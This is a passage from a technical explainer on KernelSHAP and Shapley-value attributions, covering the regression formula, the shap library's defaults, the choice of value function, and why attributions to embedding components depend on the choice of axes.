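Suppose the background for the applicant above is three past applicants whose scores average 640. To find v for the coalition "income", the lender copies the three past applications and replaces the income in each copy with the new applicant's, leaving savings and postcode unchanged. If the model scores the copies at 641, 644 and 647, the average is 644, so income alone is worth 4 points.

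The last step doesn't need a search, because Covert and Lee give the solution as a formula. Write each sampled coalition as a column z of ones and zeros, and let **1** be a column of ones. Two averages over the sample are needed:

A = (1/n) Σ z zᵀ

b = (1/n) Σ z [v(z) − v(∅)]

A is a d × d table that records how often each feature, and each pair of features, was present. The list b has one entry per feature, which adds up v(z) − v(∅) over the samples where the feature was present and divides by n. The attributions are

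φ = A⁻¹ (b − **1** × [**1**ᵀA⁻¹b − v(N) + v(∅)] / [**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**])

A⁻¹b is the ordinary regression answer with v(∅) as the starting value and no constraint on the total. The first pair of square brackets gives the amount by which this answer exceeds the required total, and the rest of the formula spreads the correction over the features.

In the three-feature game, suppose each of the six intermediate coalitions appears once. Each feature is present in half of them and each pair of features in one sixth, so A has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere. The entries of b are 3, 7/3 and 1. Without the constraint, the solution is 5.2, 3.2 and −0.8, which sums to 7.6 instead of 10. The correction adds 0.8 to each attribution, which again gives 6, 4 and 0.

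The model's outputs affect the solution only through b and the values for the empty and full coalitions, while A depends only on which coalitions were drawn. Each run of the model on a coalition helps to estimate every attribution. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression took fewer model evaluations than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately.

If the sampled coalitions are too few or too similar, A has no inverse and the regression has no unique solution. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that random sampling can never rule this out, though a large sample makes it very unlikely.

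### What the library's defaults do to the output

Most people use KernelSHAP through shap, the Python library that Lundberg started, and keep most of its default settings. The documentation for KernelExplainer, the class that runs KernelSHAP, lists four settings that can change the results considerably.

The number of samples is 2d + 2,048 by default. With 11 features the default is 2,070, more than the 2,046 possible intermediate coalitions, so the library can evaluate them all. With 12 features there are 4,094 intermediate coalitions, and the library has to sample. For a 768-component embedding the default is 3,584 samples. Using more samples makes the attributions vary less between runs but increases the running time proportionally. Each sample is a coalition that the library runs on every row of the background data, although the documentation describes the setting as the number of times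 the model is re-evaluated. The R package *kernelshap* instead calculates exact values for up to 8 features by default, and combines exact calculation with paired sampling for more than 8.

The regularisation setting, l1_reg, has a much larger effect on models with many features. It controls a first pass that selects features before the final fit. The default, "num_features(10)", keeps ten features and gives all the others an attribution of exactly 0. The attributions must still add up to the prediction minus the starting value, so the whole difference is divided among the ten selected features. If the library kept only one feature in the three-feature game, that feature would get all 10 points.

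The theorem requires a fit with no penalty or selection, so these numbers are generally no longer Shapley values, even when the library has evaluated every coalition. In a model with 11 features that all matter, at least one gets 0. For the 768-component embedding, the default setting gives at least 758 components a value of 0 even if the classifier uses all of them, so the short list is not evidence that the classifier relies on only ten. Estimating the full set of Shapley values requires changing the setting.

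This default took effect in version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to 5 March 2025 without listing the change. An old example from Contextual AI, another explanation library, includes a shap warning that the change would arrive in version 0.29. Before version 0.47.0, the library selected features only when it had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions, and it used a statistical criterion, AIC, to decide how many to keep. The same script can therefore give noticeably different attributions before and after an update, so published KernelSHAP results are hard to compare without knowing the version and this setting.

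The link function sets the units in which the attributions add up. The default, "identity", leaves the model's output as it is. For a model that returns a probability p, the alternative "logit" converts it to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The library averages the probabilities for each coalition before converting the average, so the regression is fitted to a different game. For example, a model with two features might give a probability of 0.5 with neither present, 0.9 with the first, 0.6 with the second and 0.99 with both. In probabilities, the second feature gets 0.095 of the total rise of 0.49, or 19%. In log-odds, it gets 1.40 of 4.60, or about 30%. Near certainty, a small rise in probability is a large rise in log-odds, so the step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds much more to the second feature's share. Version 0.47.0 also fixed errors in how KernelExplainer handled the logit option, which is another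 reason to treat older log-odds results with some care.

The background data has no default, so the user must supply it. The documentation suggests the whole training set for small problems, and for larger ones either a single reference row or a summary made with shap.kmeans, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with one weighted row. A smaller background is mainly for speed. The Contextual AI example uses data on 891 passengers of the *Titanic* as background, and shap displays a warning that this many rows could be slow. With 3,584 coalitions, 891 background rows would require about 3.2 million model evaluations for a single prediction, compared with 35,840 for a summary of 10 rows.

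A summary also changes what the attributions measure. The starting value becomes the model's average output over the summary rows, which can differ from its average over the real rows, and every coalition's worth can change too. A single reference row is the most extreme summary, because each absent feature then takes one fixed value. If that row is all zeros, as in the documentation's example, the applicant's income is compared with an income of zero.

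## What the SHAP approximations assume about absent features

KernelSHAP computes the worth of a coalition by filling in the absent features from background rows and averaging the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a different value function, which is harder to compute, and treated the background rows as a way to approximate it. They also gave a cruder approximation, which replaces all the background rows with their average.

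### From the conditional mean to the mean input

Suppose only the applicant's income counts as present. Lundberg and Lee define v for this coalition as the model's mean score over people who have exactly her income. In general,

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where E is a mean over the data, X is a randomly drawn input, x is the input being explained, and the subscript S picks out the features in the coalition. This is the conditional value function. If people on her income tend to have little saved, then mostly low savings go into the mean.

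Hardly any dataset has enough people on exactly £24,000, so Lundberg and Lee approximate:

v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here R stands for the absent features. Their values now come from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's income. This is the marginal value function, which KernelSHAP estimates from background rows. It equals the conditional value function if the absent features are independent of the present ones, meaning here that savings and the other absent features are distributed the same way at every income.

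A last approximation moves the mean inside the model:

v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_R])

The model now runs once per coalition, with each absent feature set to its average. This changes nothing for a linear model, but it can change a lot for other models, even with a single feature. Take f(x) = x², where x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The output is always 1, so if the starting value is the mean output, the attribution at x = 1 is 0. That seems right for a feature whose value never makes a difference. If the starting value is instead the output at the mean input, f(0) = 0, the attribution is 1, because x is being compared with a value that never occurs.

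Averages of real features can be just as odd. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a gender variable gives a person who is half female. Another common choice is a row of zeros, but what it represents depends on how the data was coded. In their example, a model's output is lower for men. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1.

The marginal step assumes only that the absent features are independent of the present ones. It takes all the absent features from one background row at a time, which keeps their relations to each other. Some methods draw each absent feature separately, which breaks those relations too. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with f = x₁ × x₂, where half the background rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Averaging over whole rows gives a starting value of 1/2. Drawing the two features separately gives 1/4,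 since both are 1 only a quarter of the time. At the input (1, 1), the attributions therefore add up to 1/2 with whole rows and 3/4 with separate draws.

### Independence and linearity enter through v

KernelSHAP assumes independent features only when it estimates the coalition values, v. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) shows this by separating the estimation of v from the weighted regression that computes Shapley values from it. The regression returns the Shapley values for any list of coalition values, however they were obtained, and assumes neither independent features nor a linear model.

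Whether KernelSHAP assumes independent features depends on whether the user wants marginal or conditional Shapley values. Marginal values need no assumption about dependence, because averaging over background rows estimates their value function v directly, however strongly the features are correlated. A user who wants conditional values but runs KernelSHAP with ordinary background rows does assume independence, and will get wrong values if the features are dependent. Linearity matters only if the user replaces the background data with its mean but still wants the average over the data.

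KernelSHAP therefore does not need:

- the model's gradients, weights or architecture;
- a smooth model, so a decision tree whose output jumps will do;
- a linear model, or one in which features act separately.

It does need:

- a value function, which settles what "absent" means;
- background data, which settle what the prediction is compared with;
- enough queries to the model for a stable regression;
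- a chosen set of features.

The user has to choose everything on the second list, and no theorem about the regression helps. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that in Shapley-based methods the value function is often the most consequential choice. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Chen and colleagues also ask analysts to report how they removed features, what background data they used and how they estimated the values.

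### Two copies of one feature

The marginal and conditional value functions differ most clearly when a dataset contains the same feature twice. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ always equals x₁. Both are −1 or 1 with equal probability, so their mean is 0. We want to explain the model's output at (1, 1), which is 1.

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
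|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions of v differ only in the row for x₂. The marginal v keeps x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from all the data, so the output is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The conditional v uses only the data where x₂ is 1, and in that data x₁ is also always 1.

With the marginal v, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). With the conditional v, whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (½, ½).

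KernelSHAP's regression gives both answers. With two features, the only coalitions between the empty and the full one are the two single features, and their weights are equal. The fit minimises

[v(x₁) − φ₁]² + [v(x₂) − φ₂]²

subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. Putting in 1 and 0 gives (1, 0), and putting in 1 and 1 gives (½, ½). Each answer also satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms for its own v, including the dummy axiom, since x₂ does change the conditional v.

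Computing the marginal v requires evaluating the model at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. This is harmless here because we know the formula for f. A trained model also returns a number for such an input, but nothing in its training data would make that number sensible.

### The case for the marginal value function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) discuss a version of this example with values 0 and 1 in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The conditional v gives the unused feature ¼ out of a total of ½. They consider this a mistake, since x₂ is obviously irrelevant to f.

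Their argument rests on a distinction between a person's features and the numbers fed into a program. A person's income and savings affect each other in ways nobody fully knows, but the program's income and savings fields affect only its output, so changing one field leaves the other alone. The income field's influence can therefore be measured by an intervention, which means setting that field to £24,000, letting the other fields vary as they usually do, and taking the mean output. That mean is E[f(x_S, X_R)], the marginal v, which is why the marginal value function is also called interventional. It requires no causal knowledge of the world, only the fact that a program's inputs cause its output.

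On this view, Lundberg and Lee were right to compute the marginal v but wrong to justify it as an approximation to the conditional v. The marginal v is itself the correct quantity, so better estimates of the conditional v would make SHAP worse. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage work on such estimates, and named the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

Janzing and colleagues also defend the marginal v against an objection from Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. At the input (2, 2) the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q, so they differ whenever p and q do, although f is symmetric in the two features. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. This seems right, because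 if nearly everyone has x₁ = 2, that value explains very little about why a prediction is above average.

### The case for the conditional value function

According to Aas and colleagues, v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction given only the features in S. Under squared error, that guess is the conditional mean. In the example with two copies, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1 and that the output is 1, but the marginal v is 0 because it ignores this dependence. Features in observational data are very rarely independent, and Aas and colleagues warn that KernelSHAP's results may be very wrong when features are dependent, even for a linear model.

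"Wrong" here means far from the conditional Shapley values. Aas and colleagues report more accurate approximations than ordinary KernelSHAP in tests on linear and non-linear models, but they treat the conditional values as the truth. Someone persuaded by Janzing and colleagues would see the same gap as a difference between two quantities rather than an error, so we can't use accuracy tests of this kind to decide which quantity is right.

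Their method keeps KernelSHAP's regression and replaces only the estimate of v. One version assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal or closely related distribution, which makes conditional means easy to calculate. Another gives more weight to training rows that resemble the input on the present features.

Some such approximation is needed because the obvious way to estimate v(S) can fail badly. Sundararajan and Najmi examine this estimate, which averages the model's output over the training rows that match the input on every feature in S. Suppose no other training row shares any of the input's feature values. Then every non-empty coalition matches only the input itself, so its value is f(x). The first feature to join therefore gets all the credit, and since every feature is equally likely to be first, they all get the same attribution, regardless of the model.

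Sundararajan and Najmi tried the conditional method on records of 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used only three of ten features. The method gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical, because values no longer repeated across records. Embedding components are long decimals that hardly ever repeat, so exact matching would give each of 768 components 1/768 of the total for nearly every text. Counting near-matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried thresholds of a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, got different attributions, and found no clear way to choose between them.

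Chen and colleagues review the alternatives and consider two the most promising. One uses a generative model to draw plausible values for the absent features, and the other uses a second network to predict the first model's output from partial inputs. Both require training an additional network, and the result is hard to check because the true conditional means are unknown outside simple artificial datasets. The marginal v is much easier to estimate, because the average over randomly chosen background rows is unbiased and becomes more precise with more rows.

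Even exact conditional values can mislead someone who reads them as facts about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model f = 100x + y and three equally common inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean output is about 67.3. The attribution to y is about +16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but here it lowers y's attribution by 24. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so y gets some of the credit for x's much larger effect on the output.

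### Which question the reader is asking

The most common view now seems to be that both sides can be right if they are answering different questions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, gave the distinction its usual name. Chen and colleagues' later survey describes one of the paper's examples, in which a model predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. This would mislead an engineer who wants to know which features the model uses, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using other features as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The survey recommends marginal values for learning about a model's functional form and conditional values for learning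 what information its predictions depend on.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, consider the model f = x₁ in two settings. In a court, x₁ is whether a convict has reoffended before and x₂ is race, and the two are associated in the data. The explanation given to the convict should assign all the credit to x₁, since the model does not use race. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. They argue that obesity should get some of the credit in this case, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and so the predicted risk.

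Michiels and colleagues split each conditional Shapley value into a direct part, from setting the feature itself, and an indirect part, from how knowing the feature changes the distribution of the absent ones. In the example with two copies, x₁'s ½ is all direct and x₂'s ½ comes entirely through x₁. A convict could therefore see that race had no direct effect. But the direct part can differ from the marginal value. Here x₁ has a marginal value of 1 and a direct part of only ½, because x₁ adds nothing when x₂ joins first. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that neither the direct parts nor the indirect parts alone add up to the prediction.

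The conditional v is also not enough to support the hospital argument. If obesity and a high heart rate had a common cause and no effect on each other, losing weight would not help, but the data could show the same association and so produce the same attribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore proposes a third value function, the mean prediction after someone sets the present features in the world, including any effects this has on the absent features. With two copies, the result depends on the direction of cause. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and the attributions are (½, ½). If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the attributions are (1, 0). This value function is probably the best match for what the patient wants to know, but it requires knowing how the features cause one another, which Chen and colleagues say nobody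 knows in the vast majority of applications.

A single reference input gives another v, and Sundararajan and Najmi argue that it has a practical use. An applicant refused a loan can do something about her debts but not her age. If the lender compares her with a reference applicant of the same age, age gets an attribution of 0, and the whole difference in the model's output goes to things she might change. But someone has to choose the reference, and the reader has to keep it in mind.

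Huang and Marques-Silva have raised a different objection, using classifiers small enough to check completely. They count a feature as irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee that decision, and they have found cases where such features get nonzero Shapley values. In an invented example, a lender approves anyone who owns a home or has no debts. Half of all applicants own homes, half have debts, and the two are independent. One applicant owns a home and has debts. Owning a home guarantees her approval, so her debts are irrelevant. The average approval rate is ¾, and the Shapley values are +3/8 for the home and −1/8 for the debts. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions give the same values, so neither avoids the problem.

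A defender of SHAP can answer that −1/8 is a sensible figure for a comparison with other applicants, because someone who knew only that this applicant had debts would lower their estimate of her chance of approval from ¾ to ½. The counterexample also depends on the choice of v. If v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee approval and 0 otherwise, the same Shapley formula assigns 1 to the home and 0 to the debts. So the objection counts against ranking features by the usual SHAP values to find out what a decision rested on, but not against the formula itself.

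All of this assumes that the model's builder is not trying to mislead anyone. Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that explanations produced after training can be manipulated. Michiels and colleagues note that people can build models whose SHAP explanations hide a bias, and therefore hide a feature the model uses.

### Linear, Max, Deep and Tree SHAP

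Lundberg and Lee also described faster methods for linear models, maxima and neural networks, and a method for decision trees came later. Each has its own value function and assumptions.

**Linear SHAP** applies to models of the form f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The attributions are

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

and the starting value is the mean prediction,

φ₀ = b + w₁E[X₁] + … + w_d E[X_d]

Lundberg and Lee give φ₀ = b, the intercept, which is a mistake unless the other terms in the mean prediction sum to zero. Aas and colleagues correctly set φ₀ to the mean prediction. Suppose a score is 500 plus 2 points for every £1,000 of income, and the mean income is £30,000, so the mean prediction is 560. An applicant with an income of £24,000 scores 548, and the Shapley value for income is 2 × (24 − 30) = −12. Adding this to the mean prediction gives the applicant's score of 548, while adding it to the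 intercept gives 488.

With the marginal v, the attribution formula holds even if the features are dependent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Dependence matters for conditional values, and Chen and colleagues describe a separate version of the formula that assumes normally distributed data.

**Max SHAP** applies to functions that return their largest input, such as the max pooling step in many image networks. For example, the inputs might be 9, 6 and 3, with an absent input counting as 0. All three inputs reach 3, so the method splits the first 3 points equally among them. It splits the next 3 points equally between the two inputs that reach 6, and gives the last 3 to the largest. The attributions are 5.5, 2.5 and 1. Sorting the inputs this way makes the running time grow only with the square of their number. The method works only for a maximum, but it can handle that step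 inside a larger network.

**Deep SHAP** combines attributions for a neural network's simple parts into attributions for the whole network. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes differences from a reference input backwards through the layers. For each part, Deep SHAP divides an input's SHAP value by that input's difference from its mean to get a multiplier, much like a slope. It then multiplies these along each path from the output back to a feature and adds up the paths. It needs access to the network's internals, and in effect it treats the features as independent and the links between parts as linear.

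Deep SHAP lacks implementation invariance, meaning that its attributions can differ between networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with x₁ × x₂ × x₃, where every input is 1 and the reference is all zeros. By symmetry, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, a layer-by-layer method gives half the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the half. Chen and colleagues class Deep SHAP as a biased estimate of marginal Shapley values, though a fast one that has proved useful in practice.

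**Tree SHAP** covers decision trees and models that add up many trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Because Shapley values are additive, it can calculate attributions for each tree and combine them. Its path-dependent version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. This picks up only the dependence between features that the tree's splits record, though researchers usually describe it as an estimate of the conditional v. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the method assumes the features follow the distribution the tree would generate.

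In the example with two copies, the true conditional values are (½, ½), but a tree that splits only on x₁ has path-dependent values of (1, 0) because it never uses x₂. A tree that splits on x₂ and then on x₁ can return the same outputs, and its path-dependent values are (½, ½). Aas and colleagues found that Tree SHAP's estimates of conditional values could be highly inaccurate when features were dependent.

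The interventional version of Tree SHAP computes exact marginal Shapley values for a given set of background rows, with no sampling error from coalitions. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background rows. There is therefore little reason to use KernelSHAP to get marginal values for a tree model. This includes boosted trees trained on embedding components, where Tree SHAP can attribute a prediction to component 217, for example, without estimation error.

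## Why attributions to embedding components say little: the mathematical argument

An attribution to an embedding component can be computed exactly and still depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and its components are the point's coordinates. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the distances between points. If the classifier first undoes the rotation, its predictions stay the same, but the attributions change.

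### The same prediction on two sets of axes

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, 1) and no intercept. For the embedding (3, −1), its prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If an absent component is set to 0, each component's Shapley value is its weight times its value, so the attributions are (6, −1).

A 45° rotation turns any pair (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). A linear classifier gives the same output on the rotated inputs if its weights are rotated by the same formula.

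| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, −1) | (2.83, 1.41) |
| Weights | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Prediction | 5 | 5 |
| Attributions | (6, −1) | (2, 3) |

The two classifiers give the same output for every possible text, but the second component lowers the score on the original axes and contributes most of the score on the rotated axes.

Another rotation points the first axis along the weights, so the rotated weights are (√5, 0) and the first component gets all 5 points. A rotation by some angle in between divides the 5 points equally. With 768 components, one rotation puts a linear classifier's whole prediction on a single component, and another gives every component exactly 1/768 of it. Someone who counts the large attributions to see how many components a prediction depends on could get any answer from 1 to 768, depending on the rotation.

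This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, because the components along the two sets of axes are different players. On the original axes, "only the first component is present" means scoring the point (3, 0), which gives 6. On the rotated axes, it means scoring the point whose original coordinates are (2, −2), which gives 2. The value functions therefore differ, and each set of attributions satisfies all four axioms for its own value function.

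The reference point doesn't explain the difference in attributions either. Rotation leaves zero at zero, so both calculations compare the embedding with the same point. In the earlier example with gender, by contrast, recoding the feature changed which person a row of zeros stood for. Replacing zero with background data would not remove the difference, because the background rows rotate along with the embedding.

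A change of units is harmless compared with a rotation. Sundararajan and Najmi list an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires a temperature to get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Temperature is still one feature after that conversion. The axiom doesn't cover rotation, which mixes features so that each new component can contain some of every old one.

An embedding model could also have produced the rotated numbers itself. Opitz and colleagues note that the similarity of two texts is, in the simplest case, the dot product of their embeddings. Applying the same rotation to both embeddings leaves the dot product unchanged. Most text embeddings now come from transformers, whose layers read from and add to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that applying one rotation to every matrix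 that reads from or adds to the residual stream leaves the network's function exactly the same, provided its normalisation steps treat all directions alike. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a language model with about 200 million parameters. Its predictions worsened by far less than the usual variation between training runs.

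Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) use this freedom in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They insert a virtual layer into an image classifier that rotates the activations and immediately rotates them back. The classifier's decisions don't change, but an attribution method can now divide the prediction along the rotated axes. They search for a rotation that separates the patterns the classifier relies on. For the class "basketball", they found four groups of axes that corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. The explanation is useful because they chose axes that separate these patterns.

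### A component has no name

In a loan table, people already know what income and age are. Rotating the table's axes would give valid coordinates, such as 0.71 times income minus 0.71 times age, but people have no use for them. An embedding's original axes don't have this advantage of familiarity over the rotated ones.

A component could still have a meaning. To look for one, an engineer might list the texts with the highest values of component 217 and see what they have in common. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, says that positive words may have similar embeddings, but that any one dimension is unlikely to describe positive sentiment. It suggests rotating the embeddings so that the axes represent concepts.

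This can work, at least for single words. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to word embeddings with 300 components. The words "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" had high values on one of the resulting axes, and "cars", "car" and "ferrari" had high values on another. "Ferrari" also had a high value on an axis whose top word was "italian". *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) explains that ICA first rescales the data so that its components are uncorrelated, then rotates it to make the values along each axis as unlike a bell curve as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to get uncorrelated components, did not find readable axes in the same embeddings. So the final rotation made the axes readable, although it added no information.

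Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, treat each component of an image embedding as an output and map which parts of the image affect it. They consider it unfeasible to examine hundreds of maps, so they merge them into one map, which no longer shows what any particular component responds to.

### Concepts share components

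A label for component 217 would be misleading if several concepts affect its value. Suppose the lender's embedding has two components and reflects two things about an applicant's letter, how much it describes steady work and how much it describes a repayment plan. Each unit of steady work adds (0.8, 0.6) to the embedding, and each unit of repayment plan adds (−0.6, 0.8). A letter with 3 units of steady work and 4 of repayment plan has the embedding

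3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0, 5)

The classifier's weights are (1, 2), which amounts to 2 points for each unit of steady work and 1 point for each unit of repayment plan. The letter scores 10. With a reference of zero, there are two ways to divide the score:

| Players | Attributions |
|---|---|
| Steady work, repayment plan | 6, 4 |
| Component 1, component 2 | 0, 10 |

Component 1's attribution is 0 because the two concepts cancel out in it, although each affects it strongly. If the applicant deleted her repayment plan, the embedding would be (2.4, 1.8), and component 1's attribution would rise from 0 to 2.4. Nobody could tell from the attributions 0 and 10 what the letter's strengths were.

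A rotation would solve the problem in this example because there are only two concepts and their directions are perpendicular. But a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and texts vary in far more ways than that. Many researchers think that networks represent the extra concepts using directions that aren't perpendicular, an idea known as superposition. If so, no rotation can give every concept its own axis.

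Most of the evidence comes from neurons, the individual numbers inside a network's layers, rather than from finished embeddings. According to *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), superposition can undermine explanations based on neurons, because single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses language models to describe neurons, found that giving such a neuron a single description produces vague generalisations. Concepts also spread over several neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) extracted readable features from three families of language models. Each feature was a combination of a few neurons, and related features reused some of the same combinations.

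### Absence has no meaning for a component

In a table of loan applicants, the marginal value function can combine one person's income with another's savings. The resulting applicant may be unrealistic, but a reader can picture such a person and judge how unlikely the combination is.

Replacing some components of an embedding with those of a background embedding may produce a vector that corresponds to no text. Many embedding models scale every vector to length 1. Suppose one such model gives an applicant's letter the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a background letter (0.8, −0.6). Mixing them gives (0.6, −0.6), with length 0.85, or (0.8, 0.8), with length 1.13. The model never returns a vector of either length, so no letter could have produced these inputs. Rescaling them to length 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it also changes the component kept from the applicant's letter. The classifier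 still returns a score for each mixture, and the attributions depend on those scores.

Using zeros as the reference is no better. If a model scales its vectors to length 1, no text has an all-zero embedding, not even an empty letter. Chen and colleagues warn more generally that a neutral, uninformative reference may not exist.

The conditional value function avoids impossible vectors in principle, but it defines the worth of component 217 alone as the best guess of the score for someone who knows nothing about the letter except that component 217 is 0.04. No applicant or loan officer is in that position. By contrast, a letter with a word removed is still a text, even if an odd one.

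### Some axes are special

The rotation argument assumes that one set of axes is as good as another, but there are good reasons to doubt this for real networks. Many layers apply a function to each number separately. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the 45° rotation comes first, the numbers are 2.83 and 1.41, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) again. The rotation has changed what the network computes, and the next layer cannot undo it. When a network's operations depend on the choice of axes in this way, researchers call the axes it uses a privileged basis.

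Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide the best evidence that this matters for attribution. They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, for example by continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They gave each neuron an attribution, kept the neurons with the highest ones, set the others to their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They ran this test on the numbers just after a function that acts on each one separately, and again one step later, after a matrix had mixed them. They needed sets about 100 times smaller before the mixing. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

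So attributions to individual, unnamed numbers can identify parts of a network that control its output. How far this applies to an embedding depends on where the embedding comes from. Text embeddings usually come from the end of the residual stream, after many rounds of mixing, and averaging the token vectors does not favour the original axes. The case for component-level attribution is stronger if the model pools by taking each component's largest value across tokens, or if the embedding is taken straight after a ReLU in an image network.

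Training can favour some axes too, even when the network's design does not. Elhage and colleagues investigated why a few coordinates of the residual stream in language models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many coordinates. They ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model with 12 million parameters showed the effect when trained with Adam but not with stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight.

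*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) has since supplied a theoretical explanation. It proves that gradient descent started from rotated weights follows the same path, rotated, while Adam generally does not. In one experiment, two copies of a transformer began with identical behaviour and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. When trained with Adam, they diverged at the first step. By the end of training, the matrices that determine what each head attends to differed by 56%.

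These results weaken the claim that an embedding's axes are arbitrary, since most of these models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. But the embeddings can still be rotated afterwards, as engineers do whenever they run PCA before training a classifier. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), for instance, had to map importances from PCA components back to the original embedding. The favoured axes also seem to be a side effect of training. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations between the layers, the models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one.

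More importantly, we can know that an axis is stable without knowing what it represents. Suppose the lender's table lost its header row. Each column would still hold the same kind of value for every applicant, and some columns would strongly affect the score, but an applicant told that column 3 had lowered her score wouldn't know what column 3 measured. The same is true of the large coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied. Their experiments addressed why these coordinates line up with the axes, but left open what they represent.

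### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one component at a time with a threshold, so it also depends on the axes. Suppose a tree with one split returns 1 if the first component is above 2.5 and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for the embedding (3, −1), and with a reference of zero the attributions are (1, 0). After the 45° rotation, the embedding is about (2.83, 1.41), and the same function returns 1 if the two components add up to more than 2.5 × √2, or about 3.54. Their sum exceeds this threshold but neither component does alone, so the attributions are (½, ½).

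The rotated function is no longer a tree with one split, however. Its boundary is slanted, and a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of many splits. If an engineer trained a new tree on the rotated embeddings, it would probably make different predictions. A linear classifier trained with a penalty on its squared weights would make the same ones. (A penalty on absolute weights, which sets some of them to 0, depends on the axes as a tree does.)

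For a tree, then, "only component 1 matters" is a real fact about the model. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) computes Tree SHAP values for embeddings with 64 components. But a tree splits on whatever columns it receives, so its reliance on component 1 doesn't show whether that component corresponds to a concept. A tree trained on rotated embeddings would also rely on some columns more than others.

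### What is missing, and what the numbers can still do

The axioms hold on any set of axes, and the Shapley values can be exact. But the reader has no interpretation of the players, which here are individual embedding components, and more samples or a better estimator would not provide one.

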